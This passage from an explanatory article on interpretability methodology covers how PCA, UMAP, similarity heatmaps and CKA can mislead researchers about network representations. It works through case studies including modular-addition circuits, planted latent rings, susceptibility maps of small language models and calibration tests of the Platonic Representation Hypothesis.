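Each component is therefore a smooth wave, and plotting one against another gives a Lissajous curve, the looping figure an oscilloscope draws from two waves. The first two components give a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. The path seems to bend steadily and turn around exactly halfway, although every step was random. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

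These waves appear because points that are close in time share most of their steps, so they are also close in space. Slow changes along the path explain most of the variance, and the slowest wave becomes the first component. Component k explains 6 / (π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. Two components therefore explain 76% of the variance even in a random walk through thousands of dimensions, so that figure doesn't show that a path is nearly flat.

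Researchers use PCA in this way to plot how a network's weights change during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did so for ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In 1,500 steps from the middle of training, the curves strongly resembled those of a random walk. A bend in such a plot is therefore very weak evidence that training changed course. However, the first component explained more of the variance than it would in a random walk, which suggests that the weights were drifting in a consistent direction. A reader would probably miss this drift without the random walk for comparison.

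### Horseshoes, false oscillations and circles

Other smoothly varying data produce similar waves. Dyer and Kording discuss a neuroscience result from Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). PCA often finds oscillations in signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same shape but start at different times. Plotting one of these components against another can produce an arch or horseshoe that looks meaningful.

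*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example. Suppose every neuron in a group responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), multiplied by its own strength a. The data then have only one component. Now suppose each neuron's response is shifted by a small time τ:

a × z(t + τ) ≈ a × z(t) + a × τ × z′(t)

The last term adds a component shaped like the slope of the bell, which rises above zero and then falls below it. This component comes entirely from the differences in timing, though it looks like one cycle of an oscillation. Some methods make this problem worse by searching for a particular shape. Dyer and Kording note that jPCA, a method designed to find rotations, has found them in data that had none.

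Circles can arise in a similar way. Suppose the similarity between the activations for two weekdays depends only on how many days apart they are, and neighbouring days are the most alike. The principal components then come in pairs, a cosine and a sine with equal variance, and plotting the leading pair gives a circle. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a related result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every point of a grid. A circle of weekdays is therefore evidence that neighbouring days have similar activations. The model might add days by rotating around the circle, but the similarity could also arise because neighbouring days occur in similar sentences.

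The same reasoning applies to GPT-2's position embeddings, the learned vectors that mark each token's place in a text. Ning and colleagues plotted the activations for successive positions and found clear wavy patterns in all fifteen pairs of the first six components, which they attribute to a helix in the embeddings. PCA would produce such waves whenever neighbouring positions have similar vectors. That similarity is still a real finding, since independent random vectors wouldn't have it, but the plots don't show how the model uses it.

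### One circle, two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value. In both, a PCA plot of the number embeddings showed a circle, with number a at (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. A score for how closely the components followed such sine and cosine waves was about 99.8% for both networks, so the circle gave no way to tell them apart.

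Zhong and colleagues concluded that the standard network used an algorithm they call the Clock, which adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°, and the sum of 120° is the position of 4. To add angles, the network has to multiply coordinates, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb. Attention can do this multiplication. The network then gives each possible answer c a score, or logit:

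Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

The network with fixed attention used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which averages the two embeddings. On the clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, exactly opposite. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and every other pair with that answer also has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which treat the two ends of the line alike and are easy for an MLP to compute. The result is:

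Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock face, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by combining several circles with different values of k.

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. One of them, gradient symmetricity, measures whether small changes to the two embeddings affect a logit in the same way. It is the average cosine similarity between the logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two gradients should be identical. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The measured values were 99.37% for the Pizza network and 33.36% for the Clock network.

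Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference a − b:

distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

In the Pizza algorithm, input pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b share the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so their logits are similar and the ratio is low. The ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network.

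The researchers also kept only one circle of the Pizza network at a time and compared the network's logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had seen the circle and tested only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as confirmation.

Some of the circles had almost no effect on the answers. The Pizza network had six, and three of them were enough for 99.7% accuracy. The other three gave only 16.7% by themselves. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these three formed early in training and that the network later stopped using them. They were still visible in the embeddings, so a PCA plot can show a clean circle that the network hardly uses.

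*On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes the conclusion that the networks use different algorithms. Its evidence includes PCA plots of the inputs to the MLP's neurons, rather than of the embeddings, in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance and the points filled a disc, as they should if the network adds the two embeddings. This is good evidence against a pure Clock, in which the points would lie on a circle. But two networks can both form a disc at this stage and process it differently afterwards, and the measures that Zhong and colleagues applied to the whole networks gave very different values for the two. The dispute is partly about how similar two computations must be to count as one algorithm. The circle of embeddings can't settle it because it is compatible with both accounts.

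### Testing the order of a ring

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes an experiment in which the correct shape was known in advance. Jerpelea had a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, write ordinary text while a program pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The program arranged the eight directions in a ring. At each token, it kept the same direction with 95% probability and otherwise switched to one of the two neighbouring directions. Jerpelea then trained a new model on the text and averaged its activations over the tokens written under each direction.

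A PCA plot of the eight averages showed a ring in the correct order. The ring might have appeared only because activations just after a switch still contained traces of the previous state. That state was always a neighbour on the ring, so these traces would pull the averages of neighbouring states together. Jerpelea therefore repeated the analysis using only the tokens before the first switch in each document, and the ring disappeared from the plot.

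A ring could still exist outside the first two components. To check, Jerpelea fitted a circle to the average μᵢ of each state i in the full space:

μᵢ ≈ u × cos(2πi/8) + v × sin(2πi/8)

Here u and v are the two vectors that give the best fit. Jerpelea then repeated the fit for every order of the states around the ring. Eight states can be listed in 8! = 40,320 orders, but each ring appears 16 times in that list because it can start at any of the eight states and be read in either direction. That leaves 2,520 different rings. The true order fitted best.

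If the order had nothing to do with the activations, the chance of this result would be 1/2,520, or about 0.0004, which is the test's p-value. The reported fit comes from layer 11 of a 12-layer model. Even if that layer was picked because it fit best, multiplying the p-value by 12 to correct for the selection would give only about 0.005.

A ring can have a small p-value without being prominent. The circle explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages. Averaged over all possible orders, a circle would explain 2/7, or 29%, because eight centred points span at most seven dimensions and a circle uses two of them. The true order is clearly unusual, but it explains only nine percentage points more than average.

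Jerpelea trained two control models, one on text written without any pushing and the other on text in which each switch could lead to any of the other seven states. For both, the true order ranked near the middle. The ring therefore seems to come from the order of the planted switches, not from the eight directions themselves. Jerpelea did not intervene on the ring and describes the evidence for it as correlational, so the model may not use the ring.

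### Similarity scores and loops

In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told language models that the days of the week had a new order and examined the activations just before the models answered a question. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), in which the score is the rank correlation between two lists of distances. The first list contains the dissimilarity between the activations for each pair of days, calculated as one minus their cosine similarity after subtracting the average. The second contains the number of steps between the two days on the proposed ring.

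For Gemma-31B, an open-weight model from Google, the score was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the usual one. The calculation uses all the original dimensions, so projection can't have produced the match. David and Fomin also shuffled the labels of the days 2,000 times for each of ten new orders, and the p-value was never above 0.005. With seven days there are only 6!/2 = 360 different rings, so even a perfect result can't have a p-value much below 0.003. For the twelve months, the p-value was below 0.001.

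A high RSA score doesn't prove that the ring is closed, because points along an open line also have neighbours that are close together. When David and Fomin described the days to Qwen-27B as a line with two ends, the score for a ring was still 0.65, compared with 0.71 when they described a ring.

Persistent homology tests for a closed loop more directly. It grows a ball around every point at the same rate. If the points lie on a ring, the balls eventually touch and enclose a hole, which remains until they are large enough to fill it. A longer-lasting hole indicates a clearer loop. Random points also produce holes, but these usually fill quickly.

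David and Fomin applied this test to everyday nouns arranged in an arbitrary cycle. In Gemma-31B, the longest-lasting loop persisted 11.5 times as long as the one in an equal number of random points of the same dimension. When they arranged the nouns in a tree, the ratio was 2.0. The test doesn't use the labels, so it can detect a loop but can't show that the items are in the right order. David and Fomin treat it as supporting evidence because they had at most twelve points. The test can also miss real loops. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that it classified some ring-shaped outputs as discs because the hole was small.

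Across eight models, those with higher RSA scores were better at naming the next day in the new order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This is some evidence that the ring is relevant to behaviour. But larger models tended to do better on both measures, which could produce the correlation even if no model used the ring.

### Does the model use the shape?

David and Fomin also replaced the activation for one day with the activation for another. When they did this in the middle layers of Gemma-31B, the model always answered with the day after the substituted one, using the new order if the prompt set one and the usual order otherwise. Random vectors of the same length produced that answer only as often as expected by chance.

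The experiment shows that the model uses this activation to identify the day and then applies the order in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model uses a ring. The prompt listed the new order, so a model that found the day in the list and copied the next entry would give the same results. David and Fomin acknowledge that they didn't identify which geometric direction carries the information. They also found that accuracy on the new order fell when models had to move two or more steps without writing out their reasoning. If a model worked by rotating a point around a circle, we might expect several steps to be about as easy as one.

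Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested a curve more directly by moving activations along it. They gave Llama-3.2 long lists of random numbers from a bell curve, and the model learned to predict further numbers with about the right average and spread. As the average rose from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curve in a PCA plot. The researchers then tried to move the activations for an average of 300 to those for 500. Moving them in a straight line towards the activations for 700 made the predicted numbers much too spread out, while following the curve in the plot kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

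Intervening along the straight line failed, which is good evidence that the curve matters to the output. But like Wen and colleagues, the researchers intervened in the last layer, so their success along the curve doesn't show how earlier layers calculate the average.

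## Do similar maps from separately trained models show a shared structure?

Similar maps are evidence that two models respond alike to certain kinds of input, but weak evidence that the models work alike inside. Researchers usually make the maps from the same text, and similar pieces of text can end up close together in both maps simply because they are similar. The text is then a confounder, a common cause that can make the models look more alike than they are. The evidence is much stronger if the maps still match after researchers account for the text, and if untrained models don't show the same match.

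### Mapping how attention heads affect each token

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared four small language models that had the same design and the same kind of training text but different random starting weights and text order. Each model had 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads, with no MLPs.

The dots in their maps represent tokens in context, and each dot's position depends on 16 numbers, one for each attention head. These numbers, called susceptibilities, estimate whether a head helps or hinders the model's prediction of that token. To calculate them, Wang and colleagues sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained weights, favouring versions that still predicted text well. They then measured how two changes in the model's loss (its prediction error) varied together:

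susceptibility = −Cov(rise in average loss from changes to the head, loss on this token − average loss)

A negative value means that changes to the head that worsen the model overall tend to hurt its prediction of this token in particular, so the head probably helps predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely, perhaps by raising the probability of a different continuation.

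The researchers calculated susceptibilities for 260,000 token sequences, 20,000 from each of 13 datasets that included Wikipedia articles, legal opinions and computer code. They used UMAP to reduce the 16 numbers for each sequence to three dimensions, then coloured the dots by eight text patterns, such as word endings, numbers and spaces. One pattern, induction, covers tokens that complete a pair seen earlier, such as the second "cat" in "the cat … the cat".

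### One body plan in four training runs

The map of the first model was long and thin with coloured stripes, so Wang and colleagues called it the "rainbow serpent". Induction tokens lay along one side and word endings along the other, and a group of spacing tokens stuck out as a "spacing fin". The other three models produced similar maps. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models share a universal body plan that results from their architecture and training data. They don't claim that the same heads do the same jobs in each model, because the four models use different heads for induction.

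The long, thin shape is the least informative part of the match. In the first model, the first principal component explains 95.2% of the variance and the second explains 2.6%. Data this close to a straight line usually produce a long, thin plot. The first component mostly reflects a token's average susceptibility across all heads, so the shape shows little more than that a token's 16 susceptibilities rise and fall together. That component explained even more of the variance, 98.8%, after only 900 of the 50,000 training steps.

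The stripes are better evidence of something learned. At step 900 the map had hardly any sorting by colour, and clear stripes appeared only between steps 9,000 and 17,500. The text contained the same patterns throughout, so the text alone can't explain the stripes. The early model is therefore a partial null model, but an untrained network would be a cleaner comparison because the model had already learned common pairs of tokens by step 900.

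### What the checks support

Wang and colleagues redrew the map with n_neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, which they reached by setting it to 1,000 on an eighth of the data. They dismissed any pattern that didn't appear in every version. This is a good defence against the false fragments that UMAP produces at low settings. But all the versions came from the same algorithm and the same data, so they can't show whether another training run would produce the same patterns.

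Other checks didn't depend on UMAP. Among induction tokens, the second principal component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Earlier research found that the model's induction circuit was developing during this period. In all four models, the heads that earlier research linked to induction also stood out in this component, though the heads differed from model to model.

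That agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. The four models have two, one, one and two induction heads among the eight heads in their second layer. If the component picked out exactly these heads in every model, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1/28 × 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/28, or about 1 in 50,000. This is good evidence that all four models have an induction circuit and that susceptibilities can detect it, but it isn't evidence that the models share the rest of the body plan.

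Wang and colleagues also plotted the average susceptibility of each text pattern over training, head by head, using about 2 million tokens. The curves had similar shapes in all four models. They come from the original susceptibilities, so UMAP can't have produced the similarity, but the researchers judged it by eye. A numerical comparison would be more convincing. It could list each token's nearest neighbours in each model's 16-dimensional space and measure how much the lists overlap. This would avoid matching heads by number, which is unreliable because head 3 in one model may do a different job from head 3 in another.

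The overlap would still need to be compared with a suitable null model. If each list contains 45 of the 260,000 tokens, the overlap expected by chance is only 0.017%. But suppose each model merely groups occurrences of the same token, one token occurs 1,000 times, and each model's 45 neighbours are a random sample of those occurrences. The lists would then overlap by about 4.5%, or 260 times the chance level, even though the models share only the grouping by token.

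The spacing fin shows why the comparison should be numerical. The fin consists of spaces that follow other spaces, and those farther out tend to have more spaces before them. The average susceptibilities also change with the number of preceding spaces, so this gradient isn't an artefact of UMAP. All four models had a fin at the end of training, but at step 9,000 a cluster of spacing tokens had detached from the main body in only two of them.

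Wang and colleagues don't know what caused the difference. The models may have developed differently or been at slightly different stages at that step. UMAP may also have turned a small difference in density into a visible gap. In the first model, the cluster remained separate when the researchers raised n_neighbors from 45 to 125, which makes an accident of the settings less likely but doesn't explain why the models differ. The researchers also acknowledge some tension between looking for universal structure and wanting a method that can detect real differences. If matching maps count as evidence of universality and mismatched maps count as evidence that the method is sensitive, no result can count against the method. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance how different two models must be for the claim of universality to fail.

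### Clusters in larger models

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to six Pythia language models with between 14 million and 1.4 billion weights. The UMAP plots look broadly alike. Spacing tokens are separated from the rest in each, though the exact geometry varies. All six plots use the same token sequences, so some of the resemblance may come from the text. Gordon and colleagues sensibly use the plots only as illustrations and look for clusters in the original data.

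For Pythia-14M, they calculated 32 susceptibilities for each of 780,000 token sequences. They subtracted each sequence's average, which removed the dominant axis that had produced the serpent shape. They then linked each sequence to its 45 nearest neighbours, gave closer neighbours stronger links, and searched for groups with low conductance. For a group that is small compared with the whole dataset:

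conductance = weight of links leaving the group / total weight of links attached to its members

If the links of a group's members have a total weight of 1,000, and links with a combined weight of 200 lead outside the group, its conductance is 0.2. A low value indicates a well-separated group. The search found 510 clusters, including months and seasons, the digit 2 used as an exponent, and opening brackets in multiple-choice questions. It also separated asterisks used for multiplication from those used for formatting, so the clusters depend on context as well as on the token.

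In one of their tests, Gordon and colleagues checked 30 examples from each of 12 clusters. In seven clusters, more than 90% of the examples fitted a single theme, and only one cluster fell below 75%. This is good evidence that the clusters are coherent, but clusters based on the text alone might be coherent too.

They also compared the clusters with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on Pythia-70M. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the cluster's sampled tokens. They found matches for 259 of the 510 clusters, and nearly all the matched features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters. However, many clusters contain a single token in a fixed context, such as "States" after "United". Both methods could find such a pattern because it is common in the text, even if the models process it differently.

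To test whether the clusters persist in larger models, the researchers kept each cluster's members fixed and recalculated its conductance from the larger model's susceptibilities. The clusters' conductance was significantly below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random groups. That comparison is too easy to pass, because a random group of 1,000 sequences contains only 0.13% of the data, so almost all of its links will lead outside the group. Comparing the clusters with groups that share the same token and similar preceding text would be a much harder test.

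Separate searches in the larger models found between 241 and 358 clusters, and most of the patterns in these clusters had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the clusters reflect structure in the data that larger models also learn to respond to. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the stronger claim that the models share an internal mechanism.

Their own theory shows why the text matters so much. It writes a token's susceptibilities as a sum over patterns in the data:

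susceptibilities of a token = Σ (strength of the pattern for this token × model's response to the pattern) − constant

Because the strengths depend only on the text, two tokens with nearly the same strengths will have nearly the same susceptibilities in any model, unless the model's responses greatly magnify the small differences. Two models might use different heads to predict closing brackets, but both would place similar closing brackets together.

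The researchers also replaced their usual sampling of altered weights with random noise, which doesn't favour weights that predict text well. This baseline still produced 288 clusters, but they were smaller and less varied, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The usual method therefore captures information that random noise misses. But the baseline used the same trained model, so it doesn't show how many clusters an untrained model would produce.

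### Maps of features

Researchers also use UMAP to map the features that SAEs find. Each dot represents the direction of one feature in activation space. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer and mapped them this way so readers can browse related features together.

Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the rich structure in such maps shows that a list of a network's features leaves out something important. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If a list of the features explained everything important, their exact directions wouldn't matter and the UMAP should look random.

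This argument needs a map of random directions for comparison, because UMAP can make random points look structured too. Features that often occur together might also have similar directions, and Apollo Research accepts that such correlations could explain part of the arrangement. It also points out that a space organized by meaning would contain a cluster of sentences about boats just because people write many similar sentences about them. Such a cluster would be real but might not be a basic unit of the model's computation.

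Features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe each one from examples of text that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature.

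For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer. When Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector, its scores were close to chance. The scores therefore seem to depend more on each token having a consistent vector than on trained weights. One possible explanation is that text already consists of many sparse patterns, and a random network passes them on largely intact.

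But the features differed in complexity. In random networks, they tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't prove SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them. So sensible labels within a UMAP cluster are weak evidence of learning. Half of the Pythia-14M clusters matched SAE features, which would be more impressive if SAEs trained on a random network matched far fewer.

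Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version they fixed the features' directions at random, in another they let the directions move only slightly from random starting points, and in a third they fixed the part of the SAE that determines which text activates each feature. These restricted SAEs scored about 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Features can therefore be interpretable without having a meaningful arrangement. This gives some support to Apollo Research's view that the arrangement is separate from the list of features. It also suggests that a UMAP of the SAE with fixed random directions would be a good null model.

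SAEs also may not find the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they reconstructed the activations fairly well. A map of an SAE's features may therefore omit most of the features that produced the activations.

Other research on how models arrange features has given mixed results. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues) reports that unexpected overlaps between unrelated features recur across different model designs, which suggests that the arrangement isn't random. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) shows that randomness could produce results similar to those of a prominent study of how language models arrange concepts.

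### Removing the effect of shared inputs

Shared inputs alone can make the similarities in two networks strongly correlated. Suppose two networks receive the same images, and in each network the similarities between its representations of the images have a correlation of 0.9 with the similarities between the original images. If the networks have nothing else in common, their similarities will still have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other.

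Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, proposed a way to remove this effect. Their method has three steps:

1. Make a table K of the similarities between all pairs of inputs inside each network, and a table K₀ of the similarities between the inputs themselves.
2. For each network, calculate the remainder K − aK₀, choosing the number a that makes the remainder as small as possible.
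3. Compare the remainders of the two networks instead of the original tables.

Cui and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier, using 20 small photographs. They made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to the trained weights. On a common similarity measure with a maximum of 1, the random networks scored 0.99, higher than the 0.95 for a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images. After they removed the effect of the inputs, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

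The researchers also tested whether the method could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, the corrected score identified all 50 trained pairs. The uncorrected score identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. In the last four blocks, both scores identified almost none. The later layers may have differed because the networks in each pair learned from different sets of images, or the method may have been too weak to detect what the layers shared.

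Researchers could apply the same idea to the serpent maps, but they would have to decide what makes two pieces of text similar. They might consider whether the tokens match, whether the preceding tokens match, and how common the tokens are. Including too many properties would remove real findings. For example, the number of preceding spaces is a property of the text, but a model has to learn to respond to it. If K₀ included that number, the correction could remove the spacing fin even if all four models had learned to count spaces.

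A simpler test would compare only occurrences of the same token after the same preceding token. Within each group, researchers could measure whether occurrences that are close together in one model are also close together in another. They could repeat the measurement many times, each time shuffling the occurrences within each group in one model. Shuffling keeps the similarity that comes from the two tokens but removes any finer agreement between the models. If the real agreement was well above the shuffled results, the models would share more than a tendency to group the same pairs of tokens. Repeating the test on untrained models would show whether the finer agreement came from training or from the wider context, which is the same for all the models.

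## What does a similarity heatmap between two models prove?

A bright cell in a similarity heatmap shows that two layers arrange the same inputs in a similar way, but not that they compute the same thing. Its brightness also depends on the width of the layers, the number of inputs and, in some networks, a few unusual images. Heatmaps have an advantage over UMAP plots that researchers compare by eye, because researchers can calculate what each cell's numerical value would be if the two models had nothing in common.

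### Two similarity scores

Suppose researchers run the same n inputs through two models and record the activations at one layer of each. They then compare how the inputs relate to each other in one layer with how they relate in the other. They can't compare the activations directly, because the layers may have different numbers of coordinates, and the seventh coordinate of one has no connection with the seventh of the other.

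Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this with a table of similarities for each layer. After subtracting the layer's average activation, the researchers multiply the activations for inputs i and j coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. This inner product is the entry K(i,j) for one layer and L(i,j) for the other. The score is

CKA = Σ K(i,j) × L(i,j) / √( Σ K(i,j)² × Σ L(i,j)² )

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when the two tables are identical apart from a scale factor. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

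Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses the order of the similarities but not their sizes. For each input, researchers list the k nearest other inputs in each of the two layers and calculate the fraction that the lists share. The score is this fraction averaged over all inputs. If k is 10 and the lists share three inputs on average, the score is 0.3.

Each cell of a heatmap holds one of these scores for one layer from each model, so a model with 24 layers and a model with 32 give 768 cells. If one model takes images and the other takes text, researchers use captioned images and treat each image and its caption as the same input.

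### The score of two unrelated models

CKA can be high for layers that have nothing in common. Suppose both layers have d coordinates, and every coordinate of every activation is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. An activation's inner product with itself is then about d. Its inner product with a different activation is positive or negative at random, with a typical size of √d.

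In the numerator of CKA, the random terms largely cancel, but the n terms for inputs paired with themselves are each about d² and add up to nd². The denominator contains the same nd² plus about n² squared random terms of size d, which can't cancel because squares are never negative. The result is

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n)

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculated the expected numerator exactly. It follows that the chance score is about r / (1 + r), where r = d / (n − 1). This is about 0.5 when the width d equals the number of inputs n. When d is eight times n, it is about 0.89, so a cell comparing two layers of pure noise would look very bright.

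Width also hides real differences between layers. Suppose two layers have a true CKA of 0.25, meaning the score researchers would measure with unlimited inputs. If the width were eight times the number of inputs, the measured score would be about 0.92 by the same approximation, barely above the 0.89 for unrelated layers. Researchers can reduce the problem by using many more inputs, or an unbiased version of CKA that leaves out each input's similarity to itself and adjusts the remaining terms.

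Neighbour overlap is much less vulnerable. Two random lists of k neighbours, chosen from n − 1 other inputs, share on average a fraction k / (n − 1) of their entries, regardless of layer width. For 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.01.

The highest similarity expected by chance also rises with the number of layers. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers should match, so they often report only the brightest cell, which creates the same selection problem as printing the best of fifteen projection plots. Two models with two layers each have 4 cells, while two models with 128 layers each have 16,384. If the cells varied independently along a bell curve, the highest of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the average and the highest of 16,384 about four. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but Gröger and colleagues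 confirmed it with simulated models made of random numbers.

Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so a graph of similarity against model size can slope upwards even if the models share nothing.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Such a graph is central to the best-known universality claim about current models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are like shadows of the same world, so models that learn from either might recover the same structure. The paper also argues that few representations work well for many tasks, so general-purpose models have fewer ways to differ.

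"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. It also compared vision models with language models, using images and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbour lists for the captions matched the vision models' lists for the images. More detailed captions improved the match.

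Huh and colleagues found that the highest overlap between language and vision models was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten, and they left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement. They also noted that models can't fully converge if their inputs contain different information, and that researchers' preference for human-like systems may explain some of the similarity.

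They chose neighbour overlap partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend in their early tests. The effect of width on CKA therefore doesn't undermine their main result, though they did select the best-matching layers.

### Shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned images, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. Representation widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. By the formula above, the chance CKA of two equally wide layers would range from 0.16 to 0.89 across these widths.

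They estimated the chance level for each pair of models with a permutation test:

1. Calculate the whole heatmap and record its brightest cell.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs so that each image goes with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
3. Recalculate the whole heatmap and record its brightest cell again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times.
5. Combine the real score with the shuffled scores and find the threshold that only the top 5% exceed.
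6. Calculate (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), and replace any negative result with zero.

For example, a real score of 0.92 with a threshold of 0.90 becomes a calibrated score of 0.2. Shuffling removes only the match between each image and its caption. The layer widths, number of layers and number of inputs stay the same, so the shuffled scores are inflated as much as the real one.

Gröger and colleagues then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' ability:

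| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The paper concludes that the trend in CKA and similar measures largely disappears after calibration. Unbiased CKA supports this better than linear CKA, which kept about half of its correlation. Calibration therefore weakened the evidence that better models are more alike in their overall arrangement of inputs, but all 204 pairs of models remained significantly more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap.

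Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, which holds that capable models converge on which inputs are neighbours. This is a weaker claim, because two models can have the same neighbours but arrange the inputs differently. They also tried a form of CKA that responds only to very short distances, and most pairs of models then scored no better than chance. The same inputs seemed to be close together in different models, but not equally close.

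As a null model, the permutation test shows only whether two models are more alike than models with no relationship. Shuffling also destroys similarity that comes from the shared inputs, so that similarity passes the test too, and researchers have to account for the inputs separately.

### How detailed is the agreement?

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers the whole dataset and depends on the sizes of similarities, while neighbour overlap covers small neighbourhoods and depends only on which inputs are in them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which difference explains the results of Gröger and colleagues.

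You et al. built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the smallest total length. They measured the fraction of links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this score also rose with model ability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968. They conclude that the models converge on global structure as well as local neighbourhoods.

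A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Some correlation with neighbour overlap is therefore inevitable, so the result is only modest evidence about larger structures.

You and colleagues also tested whether models agree on distances. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on its length in the two models, D₁ and D₂, after putting both on a common scale:

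weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, its weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01. At these settings, the calibrated neighbour overlap fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the score for trees fell by similar amounts.

The last figure comes from a setting where a mismatch of just 1% reduces a link's weight to 0.37, so it doesn't show that the distances are unrelated. The upward trend with model ability also became flatter as the test became stricter, which is more informative.

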